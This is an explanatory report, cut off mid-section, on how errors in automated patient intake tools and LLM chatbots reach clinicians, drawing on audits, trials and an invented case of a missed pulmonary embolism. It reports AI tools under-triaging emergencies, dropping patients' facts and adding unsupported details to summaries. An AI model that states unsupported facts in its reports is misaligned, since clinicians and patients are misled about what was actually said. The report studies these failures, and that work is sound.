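# How errors in automated patient intake propagate into clinician decisions

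## How automated intake works and how its output reaches the clinician

Automated intake is software that questions a patient before a medical visit and passes the result to a clinician or a booking queue. Patients answer on a phone, a home computer or a tablet in the waiting room. Depending on the product, the software produces a short text drawn from the patient's answers (the intake summary), an urgency rating used to sort patients (triage), a ranked list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), or all three.

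The first computerised history-taking systems date from the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (2022), a study of a Japanese hospital that uses such software. Health systems now adopt these systems to shorten phone queues and save doctors' time. Much of the saving comes from doctors starting with the software's account of the problem, so any mistake in that account enters the consultation too.

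### Three kinds of tool

A symptom checker turns reported symptoms into possible diagnoses, an urgency level, or both. The simplest ones follow fixed rules written by clinicians, such as telling a patient who reports crushing chest pain and sweating to call an ambulance. Others calculate probabilities, including the one run by Healthdirect, Australia's government-funded health line. Its engine, made by Infermedica, uses Bayesian logic, according to Healthdirect Australia's *symptom checker gen2 paves the way to the national virtual front door*.

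A Bayesian engine starts from how common each condition is and adjusts the estimate with every answer. As an invented example, suppose 2% of breathless people who use a checker have a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and swelling in one calf is five times as common in people with the clot as in those without. A "yes" to the calf question moves the odds from 2 to 98 up to 10 to 98, so the probability rises from 2% to about 9%. If the threshold for sending someone to hospital is 5%, that answer alone is enough to cross it. If the checker never asks the question, or the patient misreads it, the estimate doesn't rise above 2%.

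Healthdirect Australia's *Quality and safety of Healthdirect's triage service statement* also describes a separate rules engine that matches the clinical recommendation to a service, based on the time of day, the user's location and each service's entry requirements. An error at this step can send a patient to the wrong service even if the urgency level is correct.

Automated history-taking systems write a narrative for the doctor, usually with a list of possible diagnoses. The best-documented example is AI Monshin, a Japanese product. The patient enters age, sex and main complaint on a waiting-room tablet, then answers about 20 questions, one at a time, with each question chosen based on earlier answers. The software converts the replies into medical terms and shows the physician a summarised history with ten ranked diagnoses. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis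 List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) describes the narrative as structured notes that relate the key symptoms to one another and place them in time. This familiar clinical format is easier to use than a page of ticked boxes, and perhaps easier to believe.

Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) let patients write freely. *Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024) includes the full, short script for one that used GPT-4 and was tried at a walk-in clinic near Toronto in 2023. The model had to work through a list of questions from existing questionnaires one at a time, skip anything the patient had already answered, follow up on vague replies and make no medical recommendations. The script left the model to judge which replies were vague. Medical professionals who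 followed the same script in text chats with other patients asked follow-up questions more often than the model did.

Google's research system AMIE is more elaborate. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE keeps a running summary, a list of working diagnoses and a note of what information it still lacks, and uses these to choose its next question. After taking the history, it asks further questions to test its leading hypotheses, then recaps its understanding and invites the patient to correct it. It presents possible diagnoses only after this step. The recap gives the patient a chance to correct errors during intake, though the patient may not notice what it leaves out.

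Commercial products blur these categories. The intake chat that K Health supplies to Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, looks like a chatbot. But the version that Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues studied in mid-2024 ran a structured interview using prediction models trained on telehealth records, with guideline rules added (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, 2025).

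### From the first answer to the decision

Ruth, an invented patient, is 64 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. She has been short of breath on the stairs for four days. Ten days ago she came home on a long flight, and since then her left calf has been sore and a little swollen. She has an undiagnosed pulmonary embolism, in which a clot formed in her leg and part of it travelled to her lung.

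Ruth opens her clinic's app and reports that she gets breathless. The software asks about chest pain, fever, cough and swollen legs. She says yes to swelling and adds that her left leg has been sore since her flight. The software moves on to her medications without asking more about the leg. These interviews are brief. Patients at Cedars-Sinai answer 25 questions in five minutes on average.

It then summarizes the patient as a 64-year-old woman with high blood pressure, four days of breathlessness on exertion, swelling of both legs, no chest pain, and no fever. The flight is now a missing fact, meaning something relevant that the patient said but that is not in the summary. "Both legs" is an unsupported statement, meaning something in the summary that is not in the source. People often call this a hallucination when a language model produces it. Each error is small, but together they change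 a description that fits a clot into one that fits heart failure, which tends to make both legs swell.

The software uses the same faulty picture to set an urgency level, an appointment within three days, and to rank its diagnoses. It puts heart failure first, then a chest infection and asthma, with pulmonary embolism eighth. Some systems, such as K Health's, would also use Ruth's medical record at this stage. AMIE had no access to records, according to *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026). Ruth's record might make the error worse, since a history of high blood pressure also points towards heart failure.

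What the doctor sees next depends on how the output is laid out. In the Boston study, the doctor received the full transcript, the summary and the diagnosis list, but the researchers withheld AMIE's draft treatment plan. Anyone who read a transcript through would see both errors about Ruth. When a trainee saw the patient in the study, the document went to the trainee and not to the supervising physician, who would have heard the case second-hand.

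At Cedars-Sinai, physicians opened a summary inside the hospital's record system and had to scroll down to see the suggested diagnoses and treatments. Zeltzer and colleagues could not tell how often physicians scrolled. In 133 of 639 visits with complete records, the software withheld its suggestions because the estimated chance that the patient needed an emergency department fell in a middle range. The physician then saw only a prompt to consider sending the patient to an emergency department.

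Ruth's doctor reads the summary and the top of the list before seeing her. The visit offers more chances to catch the errors. Ruth may mention the flight again, or the doctor may notice that only one leg is swollen or find her oxygen level lower than expected. In a video visit, the doctor can't do most of the examination. In interviews after the Boston study, doctors said that AMIE had shifted their visits from gathering data to verifying it, according to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam. Verifying works well when the doctor happens to check the part that is wrong, but nothing in Ruth's summary marks "both legs" as doubtful.

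The doctor prescribes a diuretic for heart failure and books a heart scan for the following week. If the summary had included the calf and the flight, Ruth would probably have gone for a chest scan that day.

### Where health systems use these tools

Almost every general practice in England already has a channel for such tools. In December 2025 the UK government's *Almost every GP now offers online access for patients* reported that 98.7% of general practices had online consultation switched on through the working day, based on replies from 96.4% of practices. It also reported that patients had sent 8 million online requests in October. The 8 million includes requests of every kind, many of which may involve no AI. Smart Triage, an AI product from Rapid Health, serves more than 200 practices and practice networks with about three million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows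 a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*.

In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, from July 2026, NHS England promises AI triage in the NHS App for more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and for all users of the app by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's replies, then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information to prioritise the case. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* gives its name as My NHS GP.

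Automated booking can bypass the clinician. According to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*, an ordinary request through the app goes to the practice's inbox, where a receptionist or doctor triages it within a target of 24 hours. Smart Triage instead lets a patient who needs an appointment choose a slot at once, and patients typically choose one three to seven days away. If the software has rated an urgent case as routine, the mistake may go uncorrected until the appointment.

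According to Healthdirect Australia's *Quarterly Report January – March 2026*, Australians started 404,362 Healthdirect symptom checks that quarter and completed 67.6% of them, though some of the quarter's figures may change. Nurses on the telephone helpline use the same engine as the symptom checker.

In the United States, Cedars-Sinai launched its service in 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *Cedars-Sinai's AI tool offers 24/7 patient support, shows promising results*. Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital chain in Massachusetts, followed in September 2025 with Care Connect, also from K Health. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes a patient who chatted with the software for about ten minutes before a remote doctor received the summary. The software also sends the doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan. Twelve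 physicians staffed the service, and in mid-December each was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day, which leaves little time for reading transcripts. Mass General Brigham warns patients in its terms of service that AI-generated content may be inaccurate or incomplete, and leaves all diagnosis to the provider's "independent professional judgment".

Atlantic Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced a test release of PatientGPT, a K Health chatbot, in August. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the chat and symptom history carry over to the virtual visit for the physician to review.

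Japan started earlier, and a magazine of the Government of Japan (2019) reported that more than 100 hospitals were using the intake tool AI Monshin, which showed possible diagnoses on the doctor's screen by the time the patient walked in. Public documents on China show plans more than actual use. In November 2025 the National Health Commission and four other authorities released a policy that sets AI goals for 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). CGTN (2025) lists triage and "pre-diagnosis" among the hospital services the policy encourages.

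### Names for what went wrong

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is. Ruth's three-day appointment is an example, because a suspected clot in the lung needs hospital assessment the same day.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information received and adjusting too little to what comes later. Ruth's doctor reads "heart failure" before meeting her. When she later mentions that her calf is sore, the doctor takes it as another sign of fluid retention. A nurse's handwritten note could have the same effect.

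Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to accept the machine's errors. Ruth's doctor, for example, skips the question about recent travel, assuming the software has covered it. High agreement between staff and software cannot show whether this is happening. Healthdirect Australia reports that its nurses and its AI agree 83% of the time, which could mean that the AI is good or that the nurses tend to go along with it.

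A clinician makes a commission error by accepting a wrong suggestion from the software, as Ruth's doctor does with heart failure. Leaving out a correct diagnosis that the software listed is an omission error, which the same doctor makes with the embolism in eighth place. Harada and colleagues counted both in a trial with written cases, where physicians could write up to three diagnoses. They recorded a commission error only if all of a physician's diagnoses were wrong and came from the software's list, so adding one wrong diagnosis from outside the list meant that the answer did not count.

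*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors* reports the case of a 55-year-old man with blood in his stool. The software ranked bleeding from diverticula (small pouches in the bowel wall) first and infectious enteritis third. The trainee physician chose enteritis, but the man had diverticular bleeding.

Harada and colleagues relate both commission and omission errors to automation bias. That fits commission errors well enough, but an omission error looks closer to the opposite, since the correct diagnosis was on the screen and the doctor trusted it too little or never read that far down. Neither label proves that the list caused the mistake. Another patient at the same hospital, a 77-year-old woman with palpitations, was diagnosed with heart failure but turned out two days later to have a pulmonary embolism. Her case counts as a commission error because heart failure was on her list, but heart failure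 ranked last of the ten diagnoses, and the trainee who saw her may well have reached it unaided.

### Counting altered decisions

Most studies measure one link of this path at a time. Three shares, multiplied, join the links:

Harmful propagation = share of intakes with a consequential error × share of those errors that the clinician misses × share of missed errors that change the decision

A consequential error is one that could affect the diagnosis, the urgency or the treatment. To use made-up numbers, if 10% of 1,000 intakes contain such an error, 100 intakes are affected. If clinicians miss the error in 40 of those, and half of the missed errors change the decision, then 20 decisions change, or 2% of all intakes.

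Multiplying the shares gives an exact result only if each share is measured among the cases left over from the previous step. Suppose clinicians catch the obvious errors but miss the subtle ones that matter most. If a study found that a quarter of all errors, caught or not, could change a decision, using that quarter in the formula would give 10 altered decisions when there were really 20. Combining rates from different tools and different patients causes the same problem, so multiplying published rates gives only a rough estimate of how many decisions are altered.

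A rise in one of the three shares can offset a fall in another. If better software halves the error rate to 5%, but clinicians respond by checking less and miss 80% of errors instead of 40%, the total stays at 20. Where an urgency level goes directly into a booking queue, the share missed is close to 100% until the day of the appointment, because no clinician has looked at it.

Judging the software fairly requires the same calculation for ordinary human intake, because receptionists mishear patients and doctors forget to ask about flights. The software in the example alters 20 decisions among 1,000 patients. That is 10 fewer than with human intake if errors in human intake would have altered 30 decisions among the same patients, but 8 more if they would have altered 12.

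Figures for that comparison are scarce. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* cites earlier estimates that diagnostic errors affect 3.6% to 5.1% of outpatients, and 21% of those unexpectedly hospitalized within 14 days of a visit. Among 146 such patients who had used AI Monshin, reviewers found errors in 16, or 11.0%. The lower rate does not show that the software reduced errors, because the hospital had no comparison group without it and the 21% comes from other patients. Both percentages also include diagnostic errors from all causes. Reviewers found a problem with the history in only 4 of the 16 cases, and a problem with ordering tests in 13. None of these figures measures how often a human gets the history wrong, which is the rate needed alongside the 10% in the formula.

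## What accuracy audits of symptom checkers and intake chatbots find

The formula for harmful propagation starts with the share of intakes that contain a consequential error. Researchers mostly estimate that share with audits, in which they give the software written patient cases, called vignettes, and compare its output with an answer doctors agreed on beforehand. Audits are quick and put no patient at risk, but they leave out much of what happens when an ill person answers an intake tool's questions. Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured error comes from the test itself.

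### How an audit works

Suppose a tester writes a vignette that gives Ruth's whole story, including the flight and the swollen left calf. Doctors decide that the right answers are pulmonary embolism and same-day hospital assessment. The tester then types the case into the software and scores the output.

First-choice accuracy is the share of vignettes in which the software lists the correct diagnosis first. Top-three accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first three. Triage accuracy is the share in which the software's urgency level matches the one agreed for the vignette. Careful audits divide triage errors into under-triage (rating a case as less urgent than it is) and over-triage (rating it as more urgent). Suppose a vignette describes an embolism that needs urgent care, and the software ranks heart failure first and embolism second and advises an appointment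 within three days. The diagnosis counts as wrong for first-choice accuracy but correct for top-three accuracy, and the advice counts as under-triage.

The main weakness of these audits is the case the tester types in. In the example, Ruth's app dropped the flight, but the tester's vignette always includes it. Real patients leave things out or misread questions, and some fit their answers to their own theory of what is wrong. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, point out that clinicians mostly write vignettes after the fact, with test results and a diagnosis that patients don't have at home. When the software asks about something the vignette doesn't cover, clinicians tend to use their clinical judgement, while laypeople guess or ignore the question, so the score depends partly on who enters the case.

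Audits also differ in who decides the correct answers. Some use a panel of physicians, and others use a single physician or the study's own authors. These audits score only the diagnosis and the urgency level, so they don't check whether a written summary matches what the patient said. A tool that recorded one swollen leg as two could pass an audit if it still got the urgency level right.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports 89% accuracy across six models, but half of its 50 vignettes described patients who needed to go to an emergency department immediately. A program that sent every patient there would have scored 50%.

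Kopka and Feufel recommend that audits use at least 45 vignettes drawn from real patient cases in realistic proportions, with two physician panels setting the correct answers and at least two people entering each vignette. They treat even such an audit as a screening step, to be followed by tests with users and then a clinical trial.

### What a decade of audits found

Semigran, Linder and colleagues set the pattern for later audits in 2015 with *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. They took 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources, split evenly among emergencies, cases for an ordinary appointment and cases for self-care. Two physicians decided the right level of care for each case, and a researcher not otherwise involved in the study entered the cases into 23 symptom checkers. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and chose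 the right level of urgency 57% of the time, as Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) report in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*.

The same group later compared the checkers with physicians on tidy written cases. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reports that physicians named the correct diagnosis first in 72% of cases and the checkers in 34%. Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 84% of cases, missing about one in six, and the checkers did so in 51%.

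Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of triage accuracy. Average accuracy in the studies of symptom checkers ran from 26% to 88%. Single language models scored between 58% and 76%, and laypeople with no software averaged 47% to 62%. The averages by urgency level are more informative:

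| Correct level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent | 53.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

On average, the software and laypeople each missed between a quarter and a third of emergencies. The language models, none newer than the GPT-4 generation, correctly classified nearly all the non-emergency cases that needed a doctor, but only about one in nine self-care cases. They therefore sent most people with minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily. The urgent-care figures for language models and laypeople have no range, so each probably rests on a single study.

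Scores for the same product also varied widely. Symptomate, a symptom checker, scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another, probably as much because of differences between the audits as because of the app itself. K Health had the lowest average of any checker, 21.5%. Those audits tested its consumer app, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for the intake service it now runs at Cedars-Sinai. Kopka and colleagues judged that 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area, most often because the vignettes were invented and too clear-cut.

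Studies of real patients are far rarer. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found four prospective studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. No study of a generative AI tool qualified. Their database search ended in November 2025, too early to include the Boston study of AMIE, which checked the system's diagnoses in real patients.

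Under-triage in these studies ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the definitions differed. The 2% comes from a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. The 17.2% comes from a Finnish study of 877 patients that compared the tool with a nurse's assessment. The Finnish researchers still classed 97.6% of the results as safe, because they accepted much of the advice that was less urgent than the nurse's. They also reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found none in which the tool had compromised the patient's safety. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and got a safe-triage rate of 91%, but the confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. None of the four studies followed patients long enough to count harm.

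A tool can also look safe by sending nearly everyone to a doctor. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 1,000 users, 200 of whom need professional care, and a checker that recommends care to 850 of the 1,000, in line with published rates. If it catches 90% of those who need care, or 180 people, the other 670 recommendations go to people who could have stayed at home. Only 130 of the 800 people who didn't need care (16%) are told so. In an intake tool, this error also propagates, because staff who see a queue full of false alarms learn to discount the urgency level.

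*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) tested a symptom checker on vignettes based on real cases that had been reported to the authorities for incorrect triage. The symptom checker chose the right triage level in 91% of the vignettes and a safe one in 94%. This is encouraging because the real cases had caused trouble, but it doesn't show that the software is better than the original triage in general. The researchers picked the cases because the original triage had failed, so almost any second attempt would look better on them.

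### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that gives health guidance, including how soon to see a clinician. Its advice goes directly to patients, without a clinician in between, but it turns described symptoms into an urgency level just as an intake tool does for a booking queue.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They then varied four details in each vignette: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack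 of insurance or transport. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 combinations per vignette and 960 responses in total.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

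For cases with a single correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale, with 93% right for "within weeks" and 77% for "24 to 48 hours". It was right for only 35% of the stay-at-home cases, where its usual error was to recommend a scheduled visit, and for 48% of the emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency responses (33 of 64), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

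All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports 28 misses in 32 responses for asthma and 5 in 32 for ketoacidosis. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health's explanation described this as an early sign of failing ventilation but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

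All five ketoacidosis misses occurred when the software was also given laboratory results. Given the symptoms alone, it sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times. Some of the results were reassuring, such as a normal potassium level, and the software cited them in its explanations. Across all the cases with a single correct triage level, adding test findings raised accuracy from 55% to 78%. For emergencies, accuracy was lower with test findings, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

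ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to vignettes the researchers added for four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it fails when the danger lies in how an illness will progress. That fits the data, but two scenarios are weak evidence for a general rule. Across both sets of vignettes, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses (17%), though the pooled mix of emergencies is no more natural than the original one.

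A relative's reassurance changed the advice only in borderline cases, where doctors might hesitate too. In those cases, the urgency level differed from the baseline answer in 3.3% of responses without such a remark and 13.3% with one. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Among urgent and emergency cases with one right answer, under-triage was 17.9% without the remark and 13.4% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The test found no evidence that the remarks caused clear emergencies to be treated as routine.

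In one borderline vignette similar to Ruth's case, one calf swells after long-haul travel, and the likely diagnosis is a clot in the leg. The physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all vignettes with that pair of answers, ChatGPT Health chose the slower option 73% of the time, and the audit counted that choice as correct. The slower option would be under-triage for Ruth because she is also breathless.

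The banner that links users to a suicide crisis line also failed to appear consistently. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses to the version without test results and in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal results, even though blood tests don't measure suicide risk.

### Whether the test format creates the errors

The prompt in this test required the software to use only the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D, state its confidence and pick an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer said these prompts were unlike anything a patient would write. The reviewer also objected that only four vignettes were clear emergencies, and that the figure of 960 responses overstated the size of the test because most of the variations hardly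 changed the answers. The researchers replied that a fixed format lets them score answers consistently, and that complete, orderly cases probably made the task easier than it would be in real use. OpenAI responded, according to Pulse Today, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company keeps updating the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection experimentally in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 published vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. The rate rose to 50% when the team rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to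 answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

The free-text misses were milder than they look from the number alone. Every one was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but much of that advice told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up in ketoacidosis) now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models judging the answers scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this as a miss. Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report, but a one-message test ends before the patient can follow up.

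An earlier experiment by the same team, using separate asthma vignettes, had shown an effect in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency level in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Anthropic's two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Together, the two experiments show that answer format can change a score substantially, in a direction that is hard to predict.

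These results don't clear ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in their region. According to the supplement, ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, so stronger models may account for some of the improvement. Most of the newer models also failed the vignette of an asthma attack without test results, in every format. The two teams disagree about how soon this patient needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases that ChatGPT Health missed. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that being seen within 24 to 48 hours was acceptable for this patient. That is one physician's view against that of three who worked from guidelines, but it shows how much a rate based on four vignettes depends on which answers are counted as correct.

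The complaint about forced letter answers applies less to automated intake than to consumer chatbots. A booking system has to put each patient in one category, and it can't attach a caveat like "unless your ketones are high" to a slot three days away. The ban on follow-up questions distorts the results more, because intake tools mostly ask questions.

Later tests still find under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a November comparison on patients' questions about breathing problems, reports it in 8% of high-risk responses for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure is based on 50 responses. These rates are well below 52%, but the cases and scoring differ, so the difference does not measure how much the models have improved.

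### When ordinary people do the typing

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how members of the public use chatbots, a step that audits skip. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

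When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

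In the chat logs, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which accounts for part of the lost accuracy. The rest was lost when participants left out correct suggestions. These omissions are understandable, since the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were correct.

The researchers also read 30 transcripts closely. In 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. In two conversations the model's first answer was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details. In two others the model focused on a single unimportant term. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care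 and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Sumant Ranji, an expert on diagnostic safety in San Francisco, concludes from this study and the ChatGPT Health test that language models do well on classic case presentations but may be unsafe when information is incomplete (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji*, 2026). Bean and colleagues' results support that conclusion. The ChatGPT Health test supports it less well, because the emergencies the software missed were in tidy, complete cases.

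The gap may be smaller for an intake tool. Participants in the study chose what to mention, whereas intake software works through a set of questions and a clinician then reads its suggestions. The participants were also healthy people playing patients, and the models date from 2024. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, a popular shortcut in testing, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tests an intake chatbot only on simulated patients will therefore probably overrate it.

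### From a percentage to a number of patients

Suppose 1,000 people use a tool and 20 of them have an emergency. If the tool under-triages 52% of emergencies, it tells about 10 of the 20 to wait. If it under-triages 17%, the rate Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured with the original prompt, it tells 3 or 4 of them to wait.

The figure of 10 may be too high, because the 52% comes from two hard scenarios, each describing a patient who is still fairly well but getting worse. If half of the 20 emergencies were classic ones, such as strokes, and the tool caught all of those, it would tell about 5 people to wait. Emergencies may also be rarer than 20 in 1,000. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume that 0.5% of the problems people bring to a symptom checker are acute and life-threatening, or 5 per 1,000 users. At the 52% rate, 2 or 3 of those 5 would get the wrong advice.

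Other factors push the number up. Someone with crushing chest pain or a paralysed arm is likely to call an ambulance without opening an app, so a larger share of the emergencies entered into the software are the ambiguous ones it handles worst. Real patients also forget to mention things, while the vignettes gave every relevant fact.

Only a very large study of real users could settle the rate. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues calculate that measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points requires 310 life-threatening episodes. If these make up 0.5% of uses, the study would have to follow 62,000 episodes of illness, including those where the person never sees a doctor.

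## How interviews and summaries lose or alter what patients say

An intake tool can fail to collect a fact during the interview, or it can collect the fact and then drop or change it in the summary. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, point out that these failures need different corrections. A doctor who doubts a summary can check it against the transcript, but the transcript won't contain answers to questions the tool didn't ask.

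The table gives an invented example of each error.

| Stage | Error | What the patient said, or would have said | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The software never asks | "I've had trouble passing urine since yesterday" | Back pain for five days |
| Interview | The patient offers a theory instead of symptoms | "My reflux is back" (chest pain when walking uphill) | Recurrent acid reflux |
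| Summary | Missing fact | "I've had a headache since Monday, and I take blood thinners" | Headache since Monday |
| Summary | Unsupported statement | "I've been coughing for a week" | Cough with green phlegm for a week |
| Summary | Dropped denial | "My stomach hurts, but I haven't had black stools" | Stomach pain |
| Summary | Past illness becomes present | "I had asthma as a child" | Has asthma |
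| Summary | Possibility becomes fact | "The last doctor thought it might be gout" | Has gout |

The harm from an omission varies. Leaving out trouble passing urine from a report of back pain can hide a sign of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which is an emergency. Leaving out a symptom the patient denied often means only that the doctor has to ask about it again. Writing "no black stools" when the software never asked is worse, because the doctor then has a reason not to ask either. Sorin and Klang want summaries to record a symptom as denied only when the patient denied it. They also describe how a patient's theory can reach the doctor as a fact, as when "I think this is anxiety" becomes "Symptoms caused by anxiety."

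### How much of the history the software collects

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a psychiatric history different interviewers obtain, using simulated patients built from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. The interviewer could not see the patient's record and had to learn the facts by asking. Each record had a checklist of facts, and the score was the share of them that came up in the interview.

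Psychiatrists and psychologists obtained 82% of the facts and medical trainees 78%. GPT-5.5 obtained 69%, the medical model Baichuan-M2 51%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 31% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. The gap between the best and worst models (39 percentage points) was much larger than the gap between the trainees and the best model (9 points). GPT-5.5 obtained 85% of the facts about the main complaint but only 56% of those about mental state, such as mood and disturbed perception.

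In one simulated interview, a patient reported feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, offered sympathy and asked the patient to say more. GPT-5.5 collected 90% of the facts in that case and Qwen3-14B collected 7.5%, although Qwen3-14B scored four out of five for empathy and GPT-5.5 scored one. A patient's satisfaction with an intake chat is therefore a poor guide to what the chat collected.

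These percentages don't transfer directly to a primary care clinic, because psychiatric histories are unusually hard to take and commercial intake tools usually have a prepared list of questions. A list makes a tool less likely to miss routine questions, but it helps less with follow-up questions, which depend on noticing that an answer matters. *Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as finding that language models tend to receive information passively and seldom ask the questions that would rule a disease out. Ruth's software made this mistake when she mentioned her sore leg and it moved on to her medications.

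The wording of a question also affects how much patients report, at least when a doctor asks it. Sorin and Klang cite an analysis of 302 consultations in which patients described more symptoms after a general opening question than after a request to confirm a problem already named. An intake chat that opens with the reason given at booking makes the second kind of request. The booking reason can also be wrong. In the Boston study of AMIE, 114 patients started a chat, and researchers excluded two of them after concerns about pregnancy or mental health emerged. Neither patient's concern matched the complaint on the chart.

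### When the patient pushes an explanation

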